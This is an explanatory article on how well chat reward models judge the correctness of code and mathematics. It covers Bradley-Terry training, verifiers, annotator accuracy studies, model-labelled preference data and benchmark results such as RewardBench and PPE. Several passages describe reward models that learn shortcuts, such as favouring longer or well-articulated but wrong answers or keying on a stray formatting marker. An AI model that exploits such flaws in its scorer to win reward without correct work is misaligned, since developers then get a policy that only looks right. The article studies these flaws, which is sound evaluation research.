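# Can general chat reward models judge whether code and mathematics are correct?

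## What a chat reward model computes and how correctness is checked

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Chatbot developers use the score to choose among several responses from a language model, called the policy, and to train the policy to produce responses that score higher. This training is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

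Most reward models are trained on comparisons in which people pick the answer they like better. A chat reward model is trained mainly on such comparisons between conversational answers, so its score estimates quality as people see it. Developers often also apply these models to programs and mathematical solutions, whose correctness does not depend on anyone's taste. A polished answer can be wrong, so it matters how closely the score tracks correctness.

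For code and mathematics, a training signal can also come from checking the answer directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the open training recipe Tülu 3 added a final stage that rewarded the policy only for verifiable success, on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek then used such rewards for most of R1's training, and finished with a stage that combined them with preference reward models.

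### Two functions and one test

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that counts how many numbers in a list lie between two limits, including the limits themselves. One response is terse:

```python
def count_in_range(nums, lo, hi):
    return sum(lo <= n <= hi for n in nums)
```

Another response comes with explanations:

```python
def count_in_range(nums, lo, hi):
    """Count the values in nums between lo and hi, inclusive."""
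    count = 0
    # Look at each value in turn
    for n in nums:
        # Keep it only if it falls inside the range
        if lo <= n < hi:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The second function is easier to read and looks more careful, but it is wrong. It misses any number equal to the upper limit because the sign before `hi` should be `<=`. Both functions correctly return 2 for the list [2, 5, 20] with limits 1 and 10. The terse function passes the test `count_in_range([1, 5, 10], 1, 10) == 3`, but the commented one fails it by returning 2.

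### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the classic procedure for collecting preferences. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

Other collections show annotators two responses at a time. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA gathered 40,476 such comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped pairs where even those differed widely. Annotators with software engineering experience judged the 8,857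 code pairs. Besides the standard criteria, their guidelines included whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, and both of these considerations favour the function with the bug.

Annotators could also mark a pair "Neither response is valid", and the team removed every sample that received even one such mark. The remaining data show which answer people liked better and include no pairs in which an annotator judged both answers invalid.

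To turn the pairs into a score, developers usually take a pretrained language model and attach a small linear layer, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons, links the scores to people's choices:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))]

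Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, y1)) gives the shorter form:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. If y1 is the response that people preferred, the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

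Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs. If the annotators preferred the commented function and the network scores it one point above the terse one, the loss is 0.31. If the network scores it one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores towards the annotators' order. The size of the push is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), so it is large for a pair in the wrong order and almost zero for a pair already far apart in the right order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) identifies this factor as a built-in emphasis on hard examples. Whether the code works affects the calculation only through the annotators' choice, and annotators sometimes miss bugs.

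*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still uses this recipe. Its reward model starts from a 72-billion-parameter chat model and is trained on human preference pairs with the same objective, in a single pass over the data.

### Why the score has no pass mark

Take a trained reward model and add to every score a constant C(x) that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt. The difference inside the loss becomes:

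[r(x, y1) + C(x)] − [r(x, y2) + C(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

The constant C(x) cancels, so the probability and the loss do not change, and the preference data cannot determine C(x). The score therefore ranks answers to the same prompt but has no built-in threshold for correctness.

For example, a reward model might give a score of 1 to the correct counting function and −1 to the wrong one. On a second prompt about sorting, it gives 6 to the correct function and 4 to the wrong one. Both pairs are in the right order with a gap of two points, so both have a loss of 0.13. Yet any cut-off low enough to accept the correct counting function also accepts the wrong sorting function. A single score also can't be read as a probability, because its sigmoid is the chance of beating an imaginary response that scores zero, and the position of zero is arbitrary.

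The missing level is harmless for some purposes. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state two lemmas: reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt give the same preference probabilities, and they lead to the same optimal policy under the usual RLHF objective, which maximises reward while penalising drift from a starting model. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues more generally that a reward model used for optimisation only needs to preserve the true order of responses. The missing level does matter when a user has one program and wants to know whether to run it.

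Developers do fix the zero point for practical reasons, but not at the boundary between correct and incorrect answers. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had to fix C(x) to combine several reward models, because a median or minimum across models means little if each has its own constants. It added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards opposite sides of zero even when both responses are correct or both are wrong.

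A more ambitious fix, proposed in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), changes the data by letting people reject all the responses on offer. It measures each score against this "outside option", so a positive score marks an acceptable response and a negative score an unacceptable one. Zero is then a real threshold for what people accept, but that can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and may also vote for a tie or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base where such votes averaged 17.1%. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the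 votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The votes cover every kind of prompt, and the drift may be smaller for code and mathematics alone. Still, the zero point of such a reward model could depend on the year its labels were collected, while the test on [1, 5, 10] gives the same result in any year.

Some developers train the network to predict a numerical rating instead of using comparisons, which ties the score to a fixed scale. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that this kind of regression beat Bradley-Terry training by a large margin on the same underlying samples. However, the rating measures overall quality, so a high rating does not establish that an answer is correct.

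### Scorers trained on correctness, and judges that write

A correctness-trained reward model gets its labels from unit tests, answer keys or proof checks. Its best-known form is the outcome reward model, which the RLHF textbook traces to a 2021 paper on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each solution has a label c, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The network outputs a probability p that the answer is correct and is trained with the loss −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]. The loss involves only one solution, so nothing cancels as it would in a difference between two scores. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a p of 0.5 means that about half of the solutions with that score are correct. A process reward model applies the same idea to each step of a solution, using a label for each step.

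The Bradley-Terry loss can also train a reward model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The textbook notes that this practice has caused confusion over names. The labels make this a correctness-trained reward model, but its scores still have no fixed zero point because the loss is pairwise.

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades responses in text, often after some written reasoning. The prompt used for MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, tells the judge to consider six criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and then name a winner or a tie. The judge can work through the list [1, 5, 10] in writing before it gives its verdict, whereas a scalar reward model has a single pass through the network. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one judgment from their text-writing reward models at more than 100 times that of a scalar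 score. They trained those models on the same human preferences as their scalar ones, so a judge that reasons in text can still have learned its standard from chat preferences.

### Checking correctness directly

A verifier is a procedure that checks correctness without a learned score. For programs, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the code on some inputs and compare the output with the expected result. The tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. If a suite includes [2, 5, 20] but no list with a number equal to the upper limit, the buggy counting function passes. The terse function can also fail if a suite requires something the user never asked for, such as an error message when the lower limit exceeds the upper one.

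The counterpart for mathematics is answer matching, in which a script extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. The script does not check the reasoning, so it marks a solution correct even if the student simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. A script that compares characters also rejects 0.5 if the key is 1/2.

Proof checking is stricter, because a program confirms that every step follows from the rules. The author must write the theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean. The checker can still accept a proof that doesn't solve the original problem if the formal statement is weaker than that problem. It also rejects sound proofs that skip steps it cannot fill in, and it cannot check proofs written in ordinary prose.

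Verifiers thus accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, and researchers have measured how often this happens for some widely used checks. Some benchmark labels come from a weaker check than a verifier. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, uses majority voting for its 183 mathematics prompts, which means sampling many solutions and treating the most common final answer as correct.

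### Measuring a scorer against a verifier

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that shows how researchers use scores and verifiers together. For each prompt, they drew 32 responses from one language model and labelled each response using checks from existing benchmarks, including unit tests for code. They discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, partly to exclude lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. PPE and *RewardBench 2* are still in use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists both among its tests.

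A smaller set, with invented scores for five responses to one prompt, is enough to show the measures:

| Response | Score | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | incorrect |
| B | 2.4 | correct |
| C | 0.9 | correct |
| D | −0.6 | incorrect |
| E | −1.2 | incorrect |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct response has the higher score. Two correct responses (B and C) and three incorrect ones (A, D and E) make six pairs. B and C each outscore D and E but not A, so the reward model ranks four of the six pairs correctly, or 67%. Random scores would average 50%.

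Best-of-N means sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score. Here N is 5, and the procedure returns A, which is incorrect, even though the pairwise figure is respectable. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark for reward models, calls best-of-N accuracy the stricter measure because ranking a single incorrect response first is enough to fail the prompt. The chance level also differs from the pairwise one, since a random choice succeeds 25% of the time in the best-of-four format that *RewardBench 2* mainly uses.

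Oracle selection gives the upper bound by assuming a perfect checker that picks a correct response whenever the sample contains one. It succeeds on the five responses above because B and C are correct. If a policy solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts, oracle selection succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^5, about 67%, for five samples and 99.9% for 32. The gap between best-of-N and this bound is the part of the policy's ability that the scorer fails to recover.

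ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, treats the score as a yes-or-no classifier. The curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted as the cut-off is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct response outscores a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counted as half. For the five responses to one prompt, the AUC is again 0.67. When prompts are pooled, the arbitrary constants affect the result again. With the counting and sorting functions, the correct scores are 1 and 6 and the incorrect ones −1 and 4. The correct response scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75, although the reward model ordered both pairs correctly. Frick and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the scores within each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which raises the AUC here to 1. The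 rescaling needs the other responses to the same prompt, so a high AUC on PPE does not mean that a fixed cut-off on the raw score would separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

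## How much correctness information human preferences carry

A preference label carries information about correctness only if the annotator noticed which answer was wrong. To catch the bug in the counting function, the annotator has to notice that the user wants the limits included, think of a list with a number equal to the upper limit, and then trace `lo <= n < hi` for that number or run the code. The function's comments don't help because they describe what the code should do ("Keep it only if it falls inside the range"), and the bug is in the next line.

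Annotators also have to search actively for errors in derivations. Suppose a solution to x² = 3x divides both sides by x and gets x = 3. An annotator who puts 3 back into the equation gets 9 = 9 and may accept the solution. But dividing by x assumes that x isn't zero, so the solution misses the second answer, x = 0. The annotator finds the error only by questioning that step or solving the equation independently.

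Annotators judge responses under very different conditions. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may have asked a question because they don't know the answer, and they can vote without running the program or redoing the calculation. A paid reviewer may have instructions to judge only correctness, a way to run the code, and as much time as the task needs.

### Developers with time to test

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested how well paid developers could identify correct code, using 660 pairs of programs from two standard sets of short coding exercises. In each pair, a person had written the correct program and a language model had written the other, which failed the unit tests. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority decided. Almost all of the team had more than two years of programming experience. Each developer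 spent an average of 6.8 minutes on a pair, or about 20 minutes for the three combined, and the majority verdicts were 84.9% accurate.

The developers also compared 352 pairs of faster and slower programs and 207 pairs of secure and vulnerable ones. They scored 74.9% on efficiency and only 59.7% on security. These scores need some unpacking, because an undecided pair earns half a point. The paper gives the size of that contribution, so the outcomes can be separated:

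| Criterion | Better program chosen | Undecided | Worse program chosen | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

When the majority picked a program on correctness, it was right 93% of the time. On security, the developers seldom picked the vulnerable program, but they rated almost three quarters of the pairs as equally secure. The code contained enough evidence to tell the programs apart, since several language models from 2024 scored 98% or more on the same pairs. The developers were generalists, and spotting a vulnerability often takes specialist knowledge. They picked the wrong program most often on efficiency, where the slower program won one pair in five.

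Asking annotators how sure they were would not have exposed these differences. No developer reported low confidence on any of the three criteria, and "very high" confidence was more common for security (19.2%) than for efficiency (11.3%). The developers wrote in their notes that they felt surest about correctness partly because they could test the programs by hand.

Several features of the study made correctness easier to judge than it is in ordinary chat data. The programs were short, exactly one in each pair was correct, and the developers knew that correctness was the criterion. In a separate part of the study, they instead chose the program they would use, as Chatbot Arena voters do. The researchers used a single language model to generate pairs of solutions to 309 newer programming tasks, and three developers judged each pair. Only 145 pairs had no conflicting preferences. Some of the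 other pairs probably contained two working programs or two broken ones, so developers could reasonably disagree about which they preferred. A chat dataset mixes such pairs with those where one answer is plainly wrong, and its labels don't distinguish between them.

The majority vote also helped. If each of three annotators independently picks the correct answer with probability p, the majority picks it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.8 this gives 90%, and for p = 0.6 it gives 65%. A single vote on a public website doesn't get this correction. However, the annotators' mistakes are probably not independent if they all skim past the same bug.

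### Reviewers with a reference solution

Annotators can work faster with a correct answer beside them. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches that automatic repair tools had written for bugs in real Java projects. For each patch, the developers saw a human programmer's fix, the output of the failing tests and the full source files, and said whether the generated patch was equivalent to the human one. Five developers judged each patch. Each developer judged about 27 patches and had agreed to spend up to an hour, which allows just over two minutes per patch.

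All five developers gave the same verdict on 118 patches (62%), and at least three agreed on 187. The mean Cohen's kappa between pairs of developers was 0.691, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is usually considered substantial agreement.

Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since five people can make the same mistake, but the study allows a partial check. The researchers ran two automatic test generators, which showed that 51 of the patches were wrong. The developers' majority had already labelled all 51 as incorrect, along with about 100 others that the tests missed. There is no comparable check on the 35 patches that the majority accepted.

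Some of the disagreement came from simple mistakes. The researchers asked 11 developers who had differed from the majority on a patch to review it again, without telling them that they had differed. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second review recovers some of the signal lost in the first.

Dataset builders can use this by filtering for agreement among annotators, as HelpSteer3-Preference did. The filter removes many mistakes, but a pair still passes with full agreement if every annotator missed the same bug.

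### Judging with and without running the code

*CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared expert labels made with and without test programs. The experts judged whether a Python function fully satisfies a web search query. One query was about how to check whether a folder exists and create it if it doesn't. The candidate function contains a check for an existing folder and a command that makes folders, so it looks like a good match. But when tested with the path `test_folder/sub_folder`, it creates only `test_folder` and not the subfolder the user wanted.

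Three Python experts labelled 1,000 such pairs by writing and running test programs, and settled disagreements by discussion. Experts who had judged the same pairs without test programs matched these labels 89.1% of the time. The tests made a bigger difference to consistency, with Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, at 0.60 without tests and 0.82 with them. But an expert needed about 8 minutes for a sample without a test program and 34 minutes with one, and more than an hour for some complex functions.

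The 89.1% is not directly comparable with the 84.9% for code pairs, because here the experts gave a yes-or-no verdict on one function, and someone who always gave the more common answer might score well above 50%. The labels based on tests are not perfect either. Gong and colleagues examined ten cases where an automated annotator had disagreed with them, and attributed three to mistakes by the human experts, such as being misled by matching keywords, and another three to ambiguous queries. For instance, a request to remove "illegal characters" from a text could mean characters that a file system forbids, characters outside the ASCII set or punctuation, and a test can check only one reading at a time.

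The three studies show that experienced people who set out to judge correctness usually get it right, even without test programs. All three studies cover code, mostly short functions or small patches. Mathematics may be harder to label, because a written derivation cannot be run and the closest equivalent is solving the problem again.

### Errors that follow the presentation

Random annotation errors do limited damage. Suppose annotators prefer the correct answer with probability q, whatever the two answers look like. With enough data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model scores the correct answer log[q / (1 − q)] higher than the incorrect one. This gap is about 2.6 points for q = 0.93 and 0.4 for q = 0.6. Random errors shrink the gap but do not reverse it as long as q stays above one half, so even mediocre annotators could teach a reward model to rank correct answers first.

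This no longer holds if mistakes correlate with visible features of the text. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*. They compared the accepted answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions with answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. By their analysis, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordier than the human ones. In a larger linguistic comparison, ChatGPT's answers were more formal and analytical and expressed less negative sentiment.

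Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the forum. They tended to prefer the human answers and rate them as more correct, but they chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39% of the time. When asked why they had preferred incorrect answers, they cited how comprehensive and well articulated those answers were. The percentages are rough, since the study had only 12 participants and used a 2022-era chatbot. The participants' reasons matter more here, because a reward model trained on such preferences can learn to favor comprehensive, well-articulated answers instead of correct ones.

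Labelling the answers carefully took the researchers considerable effort. Two of them independently marked up 20 answers, sentence by sentence, using a list of 24 codes for correctness and other qualities. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, was 0.45, which they considered too low to continue, so they met again to resolve the conflicts and refine the definitions. The researchers spent five weeks developing the codes and held six meetings. Voters in an ordinary preference comparison don't agree on definitions first, so each applies their own idea of what makes an answer better.

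### Labels from other models

Careful human labels are expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that a judgment by three developers costs $6.10 even at California's minimum wage, while one from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open language model, costs about a hundredth of that. Many preference datasets therefore take their labels from other models, and humans can supply only a small share.

The open Skywork collection, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), is a good example because many reward models have been trained on it. People labelled about 13,900 of its 81,973 pairs, or 17%, and nearly half of those concern safety. GPT-4 labelled 8,504. An earlier reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the remaining 59,539, which come from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models write both the questions and the answers. The Magpie pairs include 29,657 on mathematics and 8,193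 on coding and debugging.

A language model wrote five answers to each Magpie question, and ArmoRM scored them without an answer key or unit tests. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. Whether a pair carries any information about correctness depends partly on the question's difficulty. If the model solves a problem on 90% of its attempts, all five answers are correct 59% of the time, and the label then reflects only ArmoRM's other preferences. If the model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, all five answers are wrong equally often, and the label again has no information about correctness.

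The selection step may have made this more common. The Skywork team averaged the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and kept the top 30% of pairs in mathematics and in coding, which favours questions where even the rejected answer scored well. The team also noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters higher than answers from models with 70 billion. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted fixed amounts from the scores of two subsets so that the stronger models' data ranked first. The correction changed which pairs they kept, but not how ArmoRM had ranked the two answers in each pair.

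One Magpie subset, magpie_ultra, has a more obvious fault. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that its rejected answers consistently contain a stray formatting marker that normally opens a conversation turn, while its preferred answers never do. The rejected answers also typically run over several turns, while the preferred ones have only one. One plausible cause is that the language model sometimes continued past its answer into an imaginary conversation, and ArmoRM ranked those responses last. The subset makes up about 30% of the Skywork data and covers mainly mathematics and code.

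A reward model can rank all of these pairs correctly by detecting the marker and ignoring the mathematics. Once the marker alone produces a large gap between the two scores, the model learns little more from the pair. The shortcut doesn't help when the model later has to compare two answers without the marker.

*RM-R1* dropped the whole subset, and *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the observation and did the same. The rest still includes another 31,754 Magpie pairs labelled by ArmoRM, so it can't be treated as a set of correctness labels. The problem also extends to OffsetBias, the part of the collection that GPT-4 labelled, where *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out differences in length or formatting between the preferred and rejected answers. OffsetBias is meant to counter the habit of favouring longer answers, so it includes rejected answers that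 look well formed but contain specific errors. If the preferred and rejected answers still look different, a reward model could learn to penalise a certain appearance without learning to find the errors.

Language models can also produce pairs by revising code. In one method from *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, a small Llama model drafted programs and a larger one, Llama 3 70B, reviewed them. The larger model revised 82% of the drafts, and each revision counted as the preferred program, though no tests were run to confirm that it was better. The researchers removed the comments from these programs, partly because comments written by a model can make faulty code "sound right". When they asked the same reviewing model to pick the correct program in their 660 human-judged pairs, it scored only 55.7%, barely above chance. Such a model may still improve many drafts, but its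 judgment is weak evidence that a revision fixed a bug.

Preference pairs can instead be built so that the preferred answer is the correct one. *RM-R1* and Xue and colleagues both trained on about 8,000 examples from Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset that pairs buggy programs with corrected versions. Its labels depend on whether the inserted change breaks the program, a narrower question than which of two answers someone prefers.

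Automated testing can supply labels for existing code too. Gong and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to label 412,080 pairs of queries and functions for about $257. The model judged clear cases by reading the code. For unclear ones, it wrote and ran a test program, fixed problems such as missing software packages, and then gave a verdict. On the 1,000 pairs with expert labels, this procedure was 93.9% accurate, compared with 89.1% for experts without test programs and 88.3% for DeepSeek-V3 reading the code alone. The comparison somewhat favours the automated procedure, because the reference labels also came from test programs. Without the repair step, accuracy fell to 85.4%, lower than when the model only read the code.

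## How often reward models rank the correct answer higher

Pairwise accuracy depends heavily on where the wrong answers come from. Suppose a benchmark builder has a short, correct counting function and needs an incorrect version to pair with it. The builder can change one `<=` to `<`. The two programs then differ by one character, so length, comments and variable names give no clue about which is correct. The builder can instead use a failed attempt by a weaker model, but that attempt will probably differ in many ways besides the bug, and a reward model can rank the pair correctly by favoring the stronger model's writing. The builder can also sample many attempts from one model and run unit tests on all of them. The correct and incorrect programs then come from the same model, and the bugs are ones it makes on its own.

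Developers mostly use reward models to score several responses from a single policy, so test pairs made by repeatedly sampling one model are closest to practice. The first widely used benchmark built its pairs differently, and reward models scored much higher on it.

### High scores on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs of responses on chat, safety and reasoning. The reasoning section has 984 code pairs, 164 in each of six programming languages, and 447 mathematics pairs. Each code pair has a correct program and a buggy one, and many differ by only one or two tokens. Each mathematics pair has a reference solution by a human and an incorrect solution by a language model. Code and mathematics count equally towards the section score.

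The best open reward model in the paper, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, scored 97.3% on reasoning. Code and mathematics make up equal halves of that score, and neither can exceed 100%, so ArmoRM must have scored at least 94.6% on each. Several other reward models scored between 86% and 95% on reasoning. These scores suggest that chat reward models could already recognise correct work almost every time.

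The mathematics pairs don't support that conclusion, because humans wrote the correct solutions and machines wrote the wrong ones. A reward model can get every pair right by preferring human writing, without checking any steps, or get most of them wrong by preferring a chatbot's fuller explanations. Reasoning scores on RewardBench went as low as 35%. Random choices would score about 50%, so 35% points to a systematic preference for some feature of the wrong answers.

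The code pairs avoid this problem, but inserted bugs may be unusually easy to notice. The programs solve standard exercises, and a pretrained network has been trained on a lot of similar code. It can therefore detect that a changed operator is unusual in a familiar function, even if it could not work out what the function returns. A bug that a language model produces by itself is less likely to stand out in this way, because the model generated that line as a likely continuation of the code.

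A larger model sometimes scored lower than a smaller one, which also fits poorly with the idea that the section measures mathematical skill. Some entries were ordinary chat models, scored by how much preference training had raised the probability of each response. Among the Qwen 1.5 chat models, the 72-billion-parameter version scored 85.5% on reasoning, below the 90.4% of the 7-billion-parameter version. Lambert and colleagues suspected that these models generalise badly to unfamiliar data.

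Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. The *RewardBench 2* team compared scores on the old and new versions and found that they agreed less closely for outside developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself. The team named overfitting to the first version as a possible reason.

### Right and wrong answers from the same model

Frick and colleagues objected that artificial errors give a biased picture of how real errors look and occur. Their benchmark, PPE, therefore compares natural responses from the same policy. It covers five public test sets with automatic checks:

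- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge
- MATH, mathematics problems with a final answer
- GPQA, graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science
- MBPP-Plus, short Python tasks with an extended set of unit tests
- IFEval, instructions that a program can check, such as rules about format

Four language models from 2024 served as policies: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each answered up to 500 prompts from every test set, 32 times per prompt. The team then discarded prompts that were too easy or too hard for the policy and kept about 128 per policy and test set, for a total of 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses. For the pairwise test, they drew five correct-incorrect pairs from each prompt.

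The team also fixed some weaknesses in the automatic checks. On MATH, a symbolic solver compared the final answers, so a response of 7/4 counted as correct if the answer key had 1¾. Some MBPP-Plus instructions were ambiguous, so the team put the standard tests into the prompt as examples and graded the programs on the remaining tests.

The table gives each scorer's pairwise accuracy. The six reward models are general-purpose ones from 2024.

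| Scorer | Parameters | MATH | MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 billion | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as LLM judge | not public | 0.86 | 0.54 |
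| Longer response wins | none | 0.50 | 0.31 |

With about 2,500 pairs per test set, chance can shift these numbers by one or two percentage points. All six reward models were clearly better than guessing on MATH, but even the best one ranked the wrong solution higher in a fifth of the pairs. On MBPP-Plus, Skywork's 0.52 and Nemotron's 0.49 are hard to distinguish from guessing. InternLM2-7B did worse than guessing, so some feature of the incorrect programs raised their scores.

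ArmoRM scored at least 94.6% on the code in RewardBench but only 54% on MBPP-Plus. The two benchmarks differ in their programming tasks as well as in the source of their bugs, so the source of the bugs may not explain the whole drop. ArmoRM also labelled thousands of coding pairs in the Skywork data. Telling the best of five answers from the worst, as it did there, may be easier than ranking a random pair, but its near-chance score on MBPP-Plus makes it a doubtful source of correctness labels for code.

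Larger models were not always more accurate. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, had the lowest MATH score of the six and scored at chance on code, while OffsetBias, with 8 billion, had the highest code score of all the models compared.

LLM judges had the same trouble with code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct solution in 86% of MATH pairs but only 54% of MBPP-Plus pairs. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored between 52% and 58% on code. Using a judging prompt from another evaluation lowered Claude's accuracy in mathematics from 86% to 63% but made hardly any difference in code. One possible explanation for the low code scores is that many of the incorrect programs handle the examples in the prompt and fail only on held-out tests. Such faults are hard to see without running the program.

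### Longer programs were more often wrong

The last row of the table shows a baseline that ignores the content and picks the longer response. It scored 0.50 on MATH, so length did not predict correctness there. It scored 0.31 on MBPP-Plus, so the shorter program was correct in about 69% of pairs. Always picking the shorter program would have matched the score on that benchmark of Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate reward model overall.

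This casts doubt on some of the good code scores. The OffsetBias model, whose training data was designed to reduce length bias, was the only reward model in the table to beat the rule of always picking the shorter program, by about five percentage points. Its score of 0.74 may partly reflect weaker length bias rather than better detection of bugs.

Human voters, however, tend to prefer longer responses to code prompts. PPE also contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and always choosing the longer response agreed with 61% of those on code prompts. A reward model that learns this preference predicts votes better but becomes less accurate on MBPP-Plus. InternLM2-7B agreed with 64% of the votes on code prompts but chose the correct program only 44% of the time. OffsetBias agreed with 60% of the votes and chose the correct program 74% of the time.

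A preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the results, though. Among all pairs where voters had chosen the shorter response, Nemotron agreed with them 63% of the time, more than any other scorer in the comparison. It evidently had no strong preference for long answers in chat, yet it performed at chance on MBPP-Plus, so removing a length preference is not enough to enable a reward model to find bugs.

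The way Frick and colleagues collected the programs may have strengthened the effect. At first, some policies gave almost identical answers to the same MBPP-Plus prompt and did not follow the request to think step by step, so the team told them to "write comments clearly explaining each part of the code". This made the programs longer and more varied. The added prose could raise a chat reward model's score, but it does not affect the unit test results. Comments also let length vary for reasons unrelated to the code.

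It is less clear why the longer programs were wrong more often. Task difficulty can't be the reason, because both programs in a pair answer the same prompt. A policy that misinterprets a task may write more to explain it, or it may add special cases that make the program fail the tests. Measuring how much the comments contributed would require repeating the test on the same tasks with prompts that don't ask for comments. The MBPP-Plus scores come from heavily commented answers to short exercises, so they may not carry over to terse code or large projects.

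### Errors by stronger models

The scores also depended on which policy wrote the responses. For each policy, Frick and colleagues averaged the ROC AUC over the five test sets. All 13 trained reward models had a lower average on responses from GPT-4o mini than on those from Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3 8B. For example, Athene-RM-70B averaged 0.71 on both Gemma and Llama but 0.65 on GPT-4o mini, and ArmoRM averaged 0.66 on Gemma but 0.58 on GPT-4o mini.

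The mistakes of a more capable model may be harder to recognise. The prompts also contribute, because the filter kept those that each policy sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left harder problems for stronger policies. In practice the two effects occur together, since developers have little use for a scorer on problems their policy always solves. A reward model that did well on responses from 2024 may therefore do worse on the output of a newer policy.

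### Newer benchmarks and scores

Some later benchmarks made the choice harder by offering several wrong answers at once. For mathematics, Kim and colleagues introduced RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), using problems from existing test sets. *RM-Bench* (2024) still used pairs of answers, and labelled its 228 code samples with unit tests and its 529 mathematics samples with reference answers.

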